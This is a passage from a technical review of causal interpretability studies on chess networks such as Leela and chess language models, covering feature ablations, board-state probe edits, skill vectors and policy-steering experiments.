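The detailed evidence comes from one position. White has a queen on h3, a bishop on d3 and pawns on f6 and g2. Black has a rook on f7, a knight on g7 and a pawn on h7. White can give checkmate with Qxh7+, because the bishop protects the queen on h7 and the knight blocks the rook's defence of that square. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.75%. Its most probable move is fxg7+, at 35.8%, and the queen exchange Qxd7 has 26.1%.

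#### The bishop's control of h7

Three sparse attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. When Lin and colleagues cut the link between these two squares in all three features, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 23.35%, or by about 0.28 in log-odds. This effect is small, given that the mate depends on the bishop protecting h7. Without that protection, the king could take the queen, so removing it on the board should nearly eliminate the move. Lin and colleagues do not report what BT4 does when the bishop is moved elsewhere, a comparison needed to interpret the effect of cutting the link.

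They attribute the small effect to redundancy, with similar features spread across many layers. The output directions of the three features are very similar, with cosines between 0.82 and 0.97, compared with an average of 0.17 for random pairs. When they steered the three features with α = −2, the probability fell to 0.7%, a drop of about 4 in log-odds.

Subtracting the features twice may make up for similar features that nobody found. It may also push the activations into a state that no board produces, and the mate could then disappear for reasons unrelated to the bishop. Lin and colleagues report no equally large edit along unrelated directions, so the 0.7% is hard to interpret. The fall to 23.35% is more trustworthy, but it shows that these three links play only a minor role.

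#### The rook's defence

The feature for squares that an enemy rook defends is active on g7 but not on h7. Lin and colleagues copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there. The probability of the mate fell to 9.32%, a drop of about 1.4 in log-odds. Several later features on h7 also changed. The feature for queen checks supported along a diagonal went to zero, and the feature labelled as a checkmate square fell by 31.5%.

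This edit adds false information instead of removing information, and the result goes in the predicted direction, since a rook defending h7 could capture the queen. The result is decent evidence that BT4 takes Black's defence of h7 into account, but the feature's uncertain label weakens it. The feature was active on a square with a knight, and if it marks knights that a rook defends, copying it to h7 adds a signal for a knight that isn't there. Copying a different feature from g7 to h7 at the same strength would show how much of the drop any such copy causes.

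#### The pawn on g2

The most convincing result involves a pawn that plays no part in the mate. When Lin and colleagues removed White's g2 pawn, BT4 switched decisively to Qxh7+. They then left the pawn in place and ablated the own-pawn feature on g2. The table shows the probability of each move.

| Condition | Qxh7+ | fxg7+ | Qxd7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 28.8% | 35.8% | 26.1% |
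| Pawn removed from the board | 91.7% | 0.26% | 0.61% |
| Pawn feature ablated | 90.6% | 1.20% | 0.28% |

Removing the pawn raises the log-odds of the mating move by 3.31, and ablating the feature raises them by 3.17, or 96% as much. Here the change on the board predicts both the direction and the size of the edit's effect, as the definition of use requires. General damage to the activations is unlikely to explain this result. Such damage might well spoil a good move, but it would rarely raise the probability of checkmate from 29% to 91% while nearly eliminating the same two alternatives that disappear when the pawn is removed. The match also doesn't depend on whether the transcoder found the network's true units, because the altered board is an independent check on the edit.

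The effects of removing the pawn and ablating the feature match less closely for the other two moves. The logit of fxg7+ falls by 4.55 when the pawn is removed and by 3.05 when the feature is ablated, while the logit of Qxd7 falls by 3.37 and 4.19, respectively. These differences don't show up in the probabilities because both moves are close to zero after either intervention.

The concept is also very simple. The input already includes the pawn on g2, and the feature is in the first layer. The match was still not guaranteed, because the edit leaves the input unchanged and later layers could have recovered the pawn from it. But the match shows that BT4 uses the location of a pawn, which nobody doubted, and we learn little from it about concepts the network has to compute, such as king safety.

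The pawn protects the queen on h3, and Lin and colleagues suggest that this protection keeps Leela from finding the immediate win. Ablating the pawn feature reduced a later queen-exchange feature by 37%. But steering the queen-exchange feature with α = −2 raised the mate's probability by only 3.62 percentage points, compared with about 62 for the pawn feature. It also raised Qxd7 by 2.03 points, whereas removing the pawn nearly eliminates that move. A second proposed link, a feature for checks by an enemy rook or queen, lowered fxg7+ from 35.78% to 32.58% when they copied it from g2 to g7. The pawn feature's total effect is well supported, but the proposed links account for very little of it.

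#### How typical is the position?

One position is not enough to estimate how often an edit matches a change on the board. Lin and colleagues chose this position, and it is unusual in at least one way, because BT4 solves nearly all mate-in-one puzzles but ranks the mate second here. The three moves also have such similar scores that a modest change in those scores produces a large change in probability. Among tens of thousands of feature activations, some will have striking effects in almost any position.

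The paper describes four more positions, including a mate in two that begins with the same knight sacrifice on g6 as Jenner and colleagues' main example. In that position, features for a rook attack on h4 are active while the network scores the sacrifice, and attention features carry the information from h4 to g6. These findings fit the earlier patching results and extend them to a different Leela network. But Lin and colleagues do not compare edits with altered boards in any of these four positions.

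The pawn test would be easy to repeat. A program could delete one pawn from each of several thousand ordinary positions, ablate the pawn feature on the same square in the original position, and plot the change in log-odds from the deletion against the change from the ablation. If the points lay near the diagonal, the result from g2 would be typical. The same program could then test features for concepts that the input does not encode directly.

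### Features for high and low values

Two transcoder features in BT4's last layer seem to track the network's evaluation. One tends to be active across the whole board when the predicted value is above 0.8 (precision 89.9%, recall 41.6%), and the other when it is below −0.8 (precision 83.1%, recall 77.7%).

The rules show only that these features correlate with the value head's output, though they look like obvious inputs to it. Lin and colleagues measured only effects on move probabilities, and no published experiment seems to have ablated either feature and read the value head. Such a test would remove the high-value feature from all 64 squares in winning positions and check whether the predicted value falls, and by how much more than after removing other features of similar strength.

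A positive result would still not show which chess concepts the value depends on, since a feature for "White is winning" could combine material, king safety and other concepts. Tracing which earlier features activate it could help identify them.

### Features in Maia-3

Monroe and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on two middle layers of an early version of Maia-3. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and later ones. Because the features appear in arbitrary order, they took the first 20 from each layer as a roughly unbiased sample instead of hand-picking them. Their captions cover 38 of these 40 features, marking six as not interpretable and one as only partly interpretable.

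Many of the other features have specific labels, such as an enemy king in danger of mate on the back rank, or a square from which the player's knight would give check. The labels are based on the positions where each feature is most active, and their precision and recall were not measured, so they may not hold for weaker activations. Monroe and colleagues did not ablate or steer any of the features.

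One of these features responds to an enemy knight pinned by the player's bishop, so the matched pin positions are a natural test for it. With White to move, it should be active on c6 in position A but not in B. If it is active in both, it detects the alignment of bishop and king, and the label is wrong. If it is active only in A, ablating it there should change Maia-3's evaluation about as much as removing the pin on the board does, after the correction from positions C and D.

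## Editing board state and player skill in chess language models

Unlike Leela, which receives the board, a chess language model receives only the list of moves played so far and predicts what comes next. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) points out that the moves determine the board exactly. A model that reliably predicts legal moves has to reconstruct much of the board.

The network has to compute from the list of moves whether there is a white knight on f3. To test whether it uses this concept, an experimenter edits the activations to represent a board without the knight, leaves the list of moves unchanged, and checks whether the model's next moves are legal on the edited board. This causal test is unusually clear because the rules of chess determine which moves should appear or disappear. For a pin or an unsafe king, experimenters have to measure how the network responds to a changed board to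 know how large an effect to expect.

Another difference is that Leela has one activation vector per square, while a language model has one per token of the game record. The vector at the latest token carries information about the whole board, so an edit meant for one square can easily alter the information about the other 63.

### Origins in Othello

The test comes from work on Othello, a game in which players place discs and flip any enemy discs they enclose. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, on lists of moves alone. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), their probes recovered the board from its activations, and editing this internal board made the model predict moves that were legal on the edited board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that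 simple directions in the activations are enough to read and edit the board if squares are labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty". A linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly with these labels, but never more than 75% with "black", "white" and "empty". Adding a direction that flips one disc cut the average number of errors in the predicted set of legal moves from 2.72 to 0.10.

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found that the 192 directions in this representation (64 squares times three labels) can be built from one set of vectors for squares and another for labels. Edits made through this structure left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. However, the researchers tried many edit strengths on each test case, which makes near-perfect results easier to get.

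*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained transformers on mixtures of Othello variants with different rules. Probes trained on one variant could be used to edit the model's board state in another almost as well as that variant's own probes, so the variants share a board representation. A small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers influences which rules the model applies. Chawla and colleagues steered this circuit on games that were still legal under both standard Othello and a second rule set. They measured how the model divided probability between moves legal only in standard Othello and moves legal only under the second rule set. Steering in one direction raised standard Othello's share from 48% to 68%, and steering in the other lowered it to 1%. Steering a neighbouring attention head did not change the share.

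These results come from models trained on randomly generated games. In Othello, models trained on human games did worse. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work on a model trained on championship games. That model could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. So it was unclear whether the method would work for chess models trained on real games.

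### Deleting a piece in chess

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from Lichess, about 120 times as many games as in the human Othello dataset. The models read the game record one character at a time. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest level of Stockfish 16, rated roughly 1300.

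A linear probe classified each square as one of 13 options: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. The best probe was right for 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained copy of the model. The untrained score is high because many squares are empty or still hold their original piece. A probe could predict many such squares from the length of the game, but *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* found that leaving them out lowered a linear probe's score only from 0.99 to 0.98.

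To test whether the model uses this information, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's vector for "my pawn on c2" from the activations without changing the game record. Karvonen did this for 5,000 positions and sampled five moves from the edited model for each. The table shows how many of the moves were legal.

| Model | Legal on the original board | Legal on the edited board |
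|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, piece deleted | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, piece deleted | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The unedited models score only about 41% on the edited board because they often try to move the piece that was removed. A much cruder edit could produce most of the rise to 92.0%. If subtracting the vector only stopped the model from moving anything off c2, nearly all its other moves would be legal on both boards.

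The lower rate of legal moves on the original board is evidence against this explanation. After the edit, 92.0% of the 16-layer model's moves were legal on the edited board and 85.4% were legal on the original. So at least 6.6% of its moves were legal only with the piece removed, such as a queen moving to the square the pawn had occupied. The model was treating the square as empty at least some of the time.

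Deleting the c2 pawn also lowered the probe's confidence about the other pawns, and about 8% of the moves were still illegal on the edited board. Karvonen could raise the success rate to about 98% by searching for an edit strength that worked for each move, but that search picks each strength by checking its result, so a single fixed strength gives a fairer estimate.

### Half a million edits

Davis and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on a 12-layer model trained on 94 million Lichess games. Each token is a square, so the move "b1c3" is two tokens, one for the piece's starting square and one for its destination. The model chose legal moves 99.9% of the time. The best linear probes classified 95% of squares correctly, compared with 78% for a probe on the embeddings, which no layer had yet processed.

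They introduced a measure called legal move probability mass. For a board *B*, it adds up the model's probabilities for every next token that could form part of a legal move:

P(legal | B) = Σ p(v), over all tokens v that are legal on B

Suppose the model gives a 60% probability to moving the bishop on c1, 25% to moving the knight on g1 and 15% to moving the pawn on d2. All these moves are legal on the original board, so the measure is 100%. With the bishop removed, the measure is 40% unless the edit shifts probability to moves by the other pieces.

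This measure uses the whole probability distribution rather than a few sampled moves, but it scores only one token, which is half of a move. When that token is a starting square, the measure gives full credit for any piece that can legally move, even if the model would then move it to an illegal square. Karvonen's test is stricter in this respect because it checks complete moves.

Davis and colleagues collected outputs from 498,058 interventions. Each probe edit removed the piece on the model's preferred square. For comparison, they added random vectors of the same length.

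| Edit | Board used for scoring | Average legal probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | original | 99.7% |
| None | piece removed | 41.0% |
| Probe direction | piece removed | 88.8% |
| Later activations added | original | 55.0% |
| Later activations added | three single moves later | 62.0% |

The 41.0% comes from a separate run with the same procedure. The probe edits more than doubled that figure, which is strong evidence that the model's moves depend on this representation of the board.

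The model's top choice stayed the same in 98.75% of cases after an edit with a random vector and in only 0.05% after a probe edit. This shows that not every edit of that size changes the move, but the comparison is less informative than it looks. The probe edit deletes the piece that the model prefers to move, so a successful edit has to change the top choice. A random vector in a 768-dimensional space is also nearly perpendicular to almost everything the model represents, so it should have little effect. Deleting a different piece at the same strength would be a harder comparison, since the top choice should then usually stay the same.

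The edits with later activations did badly, but they are not a fair test of activation patching. Davis and colleagues added a scaled copy of the vector from six tokens later to the current vector, whereas patching replaces the current one. Six tokens normally cover three single moves, so the added vector came from a point where the other player was to move. The result blended two boards with different sides to move, so it's unsurprising that many of the predicted moves were illegal on both.

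In one example, Davis and colleagues moved pieces in the model's board state rather than only deleting them. After the moves e2e4 d7d5, the model gave a 75.8% probability to capturing the pawn on d5. They edited four squares at once, so that Black's pawns stood on d7 and e5 instead of d5 and e7, which left White's e-pawn with no legal moves. The model then gave a negligible probability to moving the e-pawn and 76% to moving the d2 pawn.

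Here the edited board can also be reached in a real game, by e2e4 e7e5, so the comparison in the definition of use is possible, but Davis and colleagues don't report the model's probabilities after those moves. Human players usually move the knight from g1 in that position, so the 76% for the d2 pawn suggests that the edit reproduced the legal moves better than it reproduced the model's normal preferences.

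#### The edits that did nothing

Davis and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations. They built some edit directions by training a probe on the autoencoder's features and others by taking the difference between average features with and without a piece. Over another 403,848 interventions, the edits scored about 41% on the edited board.

The autoencoder edits had almost no practical effect, scoring 41% when no edit at all scores 41.0%. Their improvement is statistically significant, but with a sample of this size even a trivial difference would be. The abstract sets the 41% beside the 88% for ordinary probes, which makes it sound like a partial success.

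Davis and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders split the activations into parts that are convenient for reconstruction but don't correspond to pieces and squares. The best probe on the autoencoder features still classified 88% of squares correctly, yet edits derived from such probes had no practical effect. Ordinary probe edits show that the model does use its representation of the board, but someone who had tried only the autoencoder edits might have concluded that it doesn't.

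Not every sparse feature fails this way. Ablating the own-pawn feature in Leela's first layer had almost exactly the same effect as removing a pawn, but that test involved a single feature, while these edits combined many features into one direction.

### Why the layer matters

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained 24 chess language models and report that the decoded boards have "no causal role in next token prediction in most of the models". Their models have the same number of layers as Davis and colleagues' model and tokenize moves the same way.

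One study tested whether a chess model uses the board state that a probe finds, without editing the board representation. Its first piece of evidence comes from an opponent that always picks the legal move that most increases the probe's error. If the model relied on what the probe detects, this opponent should be good at provoking illegal replies. Against a model trained on 10 million random games, it provoked one in 54.1% of games, compared with 67.3% for an opponent playing random legal moves and 97.2% for one that looked directly for illegal replies.

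They also compared two gradients with respect to the final activations, one for the probe's error and one for the model's error in predicting the next token. The gradients were almost perpendicular in every model.

All of this concerns the last layer, and Karvonen's experiments suggest that the last layer is the wrong place to look. When Karvonen edited a single layer of the 8-layer model, the share of moves that were legal on the edited board depended heavily on which layer it was:

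| Layer edited | Legal on the edited board |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

The figure is 41.0% with no edit, so an edit at layer 8 barely changes it, and edits at layers 1 and 2 make it worse. By layer 8, the model has probably already used the board to choose its move, although a probe can still find the information in the residual stream. If so, Balogh and Jelasity are probably right about the last layer, but their evidence doesn't show that the board has no causal role earlier in the network.

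They also found that, in the same model trained on random games, only 14.4% of the illegal moves provoked by the first opponent would have been legal on the board that the probe decoded. In the other cases, the decoded board was accurate enough to rule the move out, but the model chose it anyway. So a model may represent the relevant part of the board correctly and still fail to apply the rules to it. Ordinary games can hide this failure, since the models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on their own test games.

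*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* found similar variation in Othello models, which use the linear board information only in certain layers and at certain points in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, OthelloGPT often has the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Their edits still worked in these positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model may combine the board with some shortcut that doesn't need the complete board.

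### How the model builds the board

In Othello, a square that a player has filled never becomes empty again, so the model can identify these squares simply from the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy this information to later tokens. After this step, and before the rest of the first layer, a probe could distinguish empty squares from filled ones with 98.9% accuracy.

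Computing the board takes more steps in chess because pieces leave their squares. In the notation of Davis and colleagues, a move to f3 doesn't name the piece, so the model has to work out what stood on the starting square, which may depend on an earlier move. This may be one reason board probes peak well into the network. *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (Mei, 2025) proposes an algorithm by which a transformer similar to GPT-2, trained on chess game records, computes the board.

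Davis and colleagues tested whether the model's activations depend on the order of moves that led to a board. They compared the final activations of games that reached the same board through different move orders. At every layer, these activations were more alike than those of games in general, and the gap in average cosine similarity rose from 0.04 at the input to 0.70 at layer 12. This suggests that later layers represent the board more independently of move order. However, games that reach the same board also tend to share most of their moves, so a better baseline would be games that share as many moves but end in different positions.

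### Player skill

Predicting human moves well requires estimating the players' strength, because beginners and masters often play differently in the same position. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) notes that chess language models adapt to the quality of the earlier moves, so weak play leads to weaker continuations. Maia-2 receives the players' ratings as input, but Karvonen's models have to infer them from the game.

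Karvonen trained a probe on activations from turns 25 to 35 to separate players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer model and 69.3% on an untrained copy. To test whether the model's estimate of skill affects its play, Karvonen took the difference in average activations between 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, and added or subtracted this skill vector at every token. The edited models played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest level of Stockfish. The table gives their scores, counting a draw as half a win.

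| Model and starting position | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The rise from 16.7% to 43.2% is the most impressive result, because general damage to the activations can't plausibly explain it. Karvonen's explanation is that after 20 random moves, the model predicts how someone weak enough to have made them would play. The skill probe supports this, since it classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. If so, adding the vector restores some of the strength the model has but wasn't using.

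The losses after subtracting the vector are weaker evidence, because almost any damage could make a model lose. Karvonen required that at least 98% of moves remain legal, which rules out complete breakdown but not a general decline in move quality. The 2.7-point gain from the standard position is also modest, and selection may explain part of it, because Karvonen reports the best of several settings. A random vector of the same length would have been a helpful control in all these conditions.

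It is also unclear how much of the vector represents skill. Games between strong and weak players differ in openings, material balance and the kinds of position they reach, and the vector might encode these differences too. After random moves, the vector might instead counteract a representation of the game as abnormal. A cleaner test would use pairs of game records that reach the same board, one through good moves and one through mistakes that cancel out. The difference in the model's next move between the two records would show how large an effect the skill vector should have.

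### Legal moves and good moves

A model that plays legal moves 99.9% of the time has to depend on where the pieces are in some way. The success of the board edits is therefore mainly evidence about how the model represents the board. It gives little reason to expect that editing king safety or mobility would also work, because a model could ignore both and never make an illegal move.

Legal move probability mass couldn't show whether a model uses a concept such as king safety. If an experimenter edited the activations to represent White's king as unsafe, a model that used this information might switch from an attacking move to a defensive one, but both moves would be legal, so the measure would hardly change.

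Pins to the king affect both legality and evaluation. In position A, Black's knight on c6 can't move because White's bishop on b5 pins it to the king. Deleting the bishop from a language model's activations should make the knight's moves available, even though the edit is to a different square. Neither Karvonen nor Davis and colleagues report results for pins separately. Pins would be a good test of whether the model applies the rules to its edited board, but a positive result could still reflect legality alone.

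A test of whether the model evaluates positions would have to measure changes in which legal move it prefers. For example, an experimenter could delete the only defender of an enemy queen from the model's internal board state, then check whether the model becomes as likely to capture the queen as it is after a real game record that leads to the same board. Adding the skill vector changes which legal moves the model prefers, but this doesn't show which concepts are responsible. The model could get better at protecting its king, counting captures or avoiding blunders, any of which would raise its win rate.

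## Effects on the policy head and on the value head

An edit can change a network's evaluation without changing its chosen move, or the reverse. Most experiments so far have measured only one of these outputs, and whether a concept appears to be used can depend on which one they measured.

### Three moves and two outputs

Suppose a network scores each move by its expected result, from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. It plays the move with the highest score, and that score is its evaluation of the position.

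| Edit | Move A | Move B | Move C | Evaluation | Chosen move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.62 | A |
| All scores lowered by 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.47 | A |
| Only A lowered by 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.55 | B |

Lowering every move's score by 0.15 changes the evaluation a lot but leaves the moves in the same order. Lowering only move A's score by 0.08 changes the evaluation by just 0.07, but the network now plays B. If the scores of A and B had started closer together, an even smaller change in the evaluation would have been enough to switch the move.

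A concept such as an unsafe king tends to affect the prospects of most moves, so we expect it to show up mainly in the evaluation. The success of a particular fork mainly affects one move. The pin edit in *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* fits this pattern, since it changed the predicted value much more often than the recommended move.

In Leela, the two outputs come from separate heads, and the policy head ignores some changes by construction. It turns a logit z for each move into a probability:

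P(m) = exp(z_m) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the move probabilities stay the same. An edit that lowers every move's logit by the same amount therefore has no effect on the policy output, but it can still change the value head's output.

In the networks that Monroe and colleagues trained, the value head first averages the final vectors of all 64 squares, while the policy head scores each move from the vectors of its starting and destination squares. Editing one square's vector after the last layer therefore changes the value head's average by 1/64 of the edit. The policy head receives the full edit when it scores moves to or from that square, and the logits of all other moves stay the same.

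### Where the edit happens

Editing the layers that the policy and value heads share can affect both outputs, while editing inside one head can affect only that head's output. Jiao and colleagues tried both kinds of edit on Maia-2, using the positions where it blunders only at low player ratings.

One experiment retrained only the last layer of the policy head, which converts 1,024 activations into move logits. Each concept had its own retrained version, and the target was always the best move. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Because the earlier layers did not change, the output of any other head that reads the same activations would have stayed the same.

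The retrained layer is in effect a probe for the best move. Its success shows that the best move can be decoded from the activations at low ratings, but not that the original Maia-2 uses the concepts in question.

Their other experiment amplified autoencoder features associated with each concept in the activations before the policy head. This raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random steering, and hardly affected the accuracy of the concept probes. This experiment is better evidence that the features influence the move. But the results cover only which moves Maia-2 chose and how good they were, so the effect on its evaluation of a position is unknown.

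The two heads can also disagree in an unedited network. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) showed this in AlphaZero-style networks for tic-tac-toe, 4×4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. It compared the policy head's probabilities with those of a second policy informed by the value head, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. An edit that seems to make the heads disagree may only reveal an existing disagreement.

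A causal study should report the outputs of both the policy head and the value head before and after the edit, and say whether the edit lies upstream of one head or both.

### Puzzles solved midway and then lost

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek have made the most detailed study of how Leela's policy changes inside the network. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025), they read the policy of Leela T82 after every layer. The 2026 revision, titled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adds the causal experiments.

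They used the logit lens to read the policy after a given layer. They set the outputs of all later attention and feed-forward layers to zero and passed the result to the unchanged policy head. They kept the later normalisation steps because Leela rescales the residual stream after every layer, and the policy head was trained on vectors rescaled in this way. The result is roughly the policy Leela would have if its computation stopped at that layer.

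The policy head was trained to read only the last layer, so readings from earlier ones could be meaningless. Playing strength suggests that they aren't. In a tournament between the policies, the rating rose from 351 for the input to 1117 after layer 11, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. (The layers are numbered from 0 to 14, so layer 13 is the second to last.)

Progress on individual puzzles is much less steady. In one, Black can win by giving up a rook on g4. The sacrifice has a probability of 88.0% after layer 10 and 61.0% after layer 13, but only 12.1% in the final output. Leela's top move is instead a rook check on f1, at 40.4%, which leads to a position that Stockfish rates as about equal.

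Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct first move is Leela's top choice at some intermediate layer but not in its final output. They required that a much weaker network miss the first move, and that Leela give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves in the winning line. Leela could therefore follow the win once it had begun. The same thing happens in several other Leela networks.

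Some forgotten puzzles would occur by chance, because the top move often changes from layer to layer. With 15 earlier readings, the correct move may occasionally come first even if Leela has not calculated the solution.

To check for this, they repeated Jenner and colleagues' look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test, patching the square of the third move had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

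The most informative test cut the link in attention head L12H12 that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. The test used 2,068 puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move ranked first after layer 13. After the link was cut, the correct move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with only 9.8% when the head's other 4,095 links were cut.

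In a substantial minority of these puzzles, the solution at layer 13 depended on look-ahead, and the final layer then demoted that solution. The true share may be higher, because the same information can travel by other routes. With the corresponding link in a layer 13 head also cut, the correct move lost first place in 44.4% of the puzzles.

### The value head, one move later

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a better score to the position after the correct move. This comparison requires playing the moves on the board and running the network again on each new position. The value head's scores therefore come from different forward passes, with different inputs, than the policy head's choice of move, and much of the work of finding the move has already been done. The result does not show that the value head detects the win while the policy head misses it.

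In the rook sacrifice puzzle, the value head gives Black a 4.5% chance of winning before the move and 97.9% after it. The averages follow the same pattern, though less dramatically:

| Puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss | Win after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

On the puzzle position itself, then, the two heads largely agree. Sandmann and colleagues tested this agreement with the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a position should equal the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each move:

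V(s) = Σ_m P(m) V(s after m)

All values here are from the point of view of the player to move in s. For forgotten puzzles, the right side gives a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the 21.6% that the value head predicts directly. The correct move contributes 12.8 of the 23.0 percentage points, since it has an average probability of 16.9% and leads to positions with a 75.7% chance of winning.

The same equation gives a rough prediction for edits. The other moves lead to positions with an average winning chance of about 12%. If an edit shifted 30 percentage points of probability from these moves to the correct one, a value head that stayed consistent with the policy should predict a higher chance of winning by about

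0.30 × (0.757 − 0.123) ≈ 0.19

or 19 percentage points. A much smaller change would suggest that the edit had affected the choice of move without affecting the evaluation that normally goes with it.

### Which concepts each layer's policy favours

If Leela has often computed the right move by layer 13, something in the last layer must demote it. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela replaces it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues propose that learned caution, which they call safety priors, overrides the tactical solution.

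To look for caution, they measured what they call concept preference. For a concept c, such as Stockfish 8's score for king safety, they computed how much each legal move changes the concept and averaged these changes using the move probabilities at layer ℓ:

Δc_ℓ = Σ_m P_ℓ(m) [c(s after m) − c(s)]

If a layer's policy gives a 70% probability to a move that raises king safety by 20 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) and 30% to one that lowers it by 40, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = 2 centipawns. This measure requires no probe. It describes which moves the policy favours, and would be the same for any player with the same move probabilities, whatever that player computes internally.

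In an analysis of 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats or exposed the opponent's king. Later layers shifted towards moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

This fits the caution hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because Leela also gets much stronger over the same layers and a stronger player may avoid reckless attacks more often. In ordinary positions, the shift could help make the final policy good.

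### Steering with the gradient of a preference

The causal test changes the activations directly. For each concept and layer, Sandmann and colleagues computed how the final policy's concept preference, Δc_L, responds to small changes in the activations h at that layer. They averaged this gradient over squares and over 10,000 positions from engine games and scaled it to length 1:

v = mean(∇_h Δc_L) / ‖mean(∇_h Δc_L)‖

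They then added a multiple of this direction to the vector at every square:

h′ = h + α · mean(‖h‖) · v

A positive α strengthens the preference and a negative one weakens it. With α = −0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation vector, which is a large edit.

The test used 10,000 general puzzles, of which the unedited network solves 88.6%. The strength of each edit was chosen on a random half of the puzzles and the solve rate was measured on the other half, over 200 random splits. The largest improvement, to 92.4%, came from weakening the preference for reducing the opponent's threats at layer 13, just before the final layer.

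With this edit and α fixed at −0.5, Leela solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved. The same edit recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, after 53 of the 8,648 were excluded because they were also in the general set. These puzzles played no part in choosing the edit, so the recovery rate is good evidence that the effect generalises to new puzzles of the same kind.

The baseline was 50 random directions, tested by the same procedure and also at the best strength for each layer. The opponent's threats, the player's own threats and the vulnerability of the opponent's king, three of the four safety-related concepts, clearly beat the random directions. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, helped only in the last layers and reached 90.9%. Many other Stockfish terms also beat the random directions, but by smaller margins.

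Steering early in the network worked almost as well. Increasing the preference for exposing the opponent's king at layer 2 reached 92.1%, though the network then failed 186 puzzles it had previously solved. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that this edit recovered, about three quarters of the gain in the correct move's log-odds appeared only in the final layer. Early steering therefore seems to work mostly by preventing the late demotion of the correct move, which supports the idea of an override.

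### Does learned caution override the solution?

The steering results show that a shift in the policy towards more aggressive moves recovers most forgotten puzzles. They don't show that Leela represents the opponent's threats and gives them too much weight, because the direction does not come from a representation of threats. Writing out the gradient makes this clear:

∇_h Δc_L = Σ_m P(m) (Δc_m − Δc_L) ∇_h z_m

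Here Δc_m is the change in the concept caused by move m, and z_m is the move's logit. Stockfish's score appears only in the brackets, as a weight on each move. The direction raises the logits of high-scoring moves and lowers those of low-scoring ones. Even a network that represented nothing about threats would have such a direction, as long as an edit could change its move preferences.

*Policy Gradient Steering* builds directions in the same way, with a reward in place of the Stockfish term. One of its experiments shows that steering can change a choice that the network's activations do not encode. A small network has to reach a goal by an upper or a lower route. Where the routes divide, its activations are the same whichever route it then takes, so no probe could predict the choice from them. Steering along the difference between average activations on the two routes had almost no effect,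 but steering along the gradient direction raised the share of upper routes from 43% to 82%.

Its chess results suggest that such directions can also be less specific than their labels. In Maia-1500, a network that predicts the moves of players rated around 1500, adding the direction for forks, pins or skewers raised the average log-probability of the correct move by about 0.40 on puzzles of that type. Adding all three at once raised it by 0.80, and every type gained more from the combination than from its own direction alone. So the directions probably share something general, such as a preference for forcing moves. The direction for the opponent's threats in Leela could work similarly.

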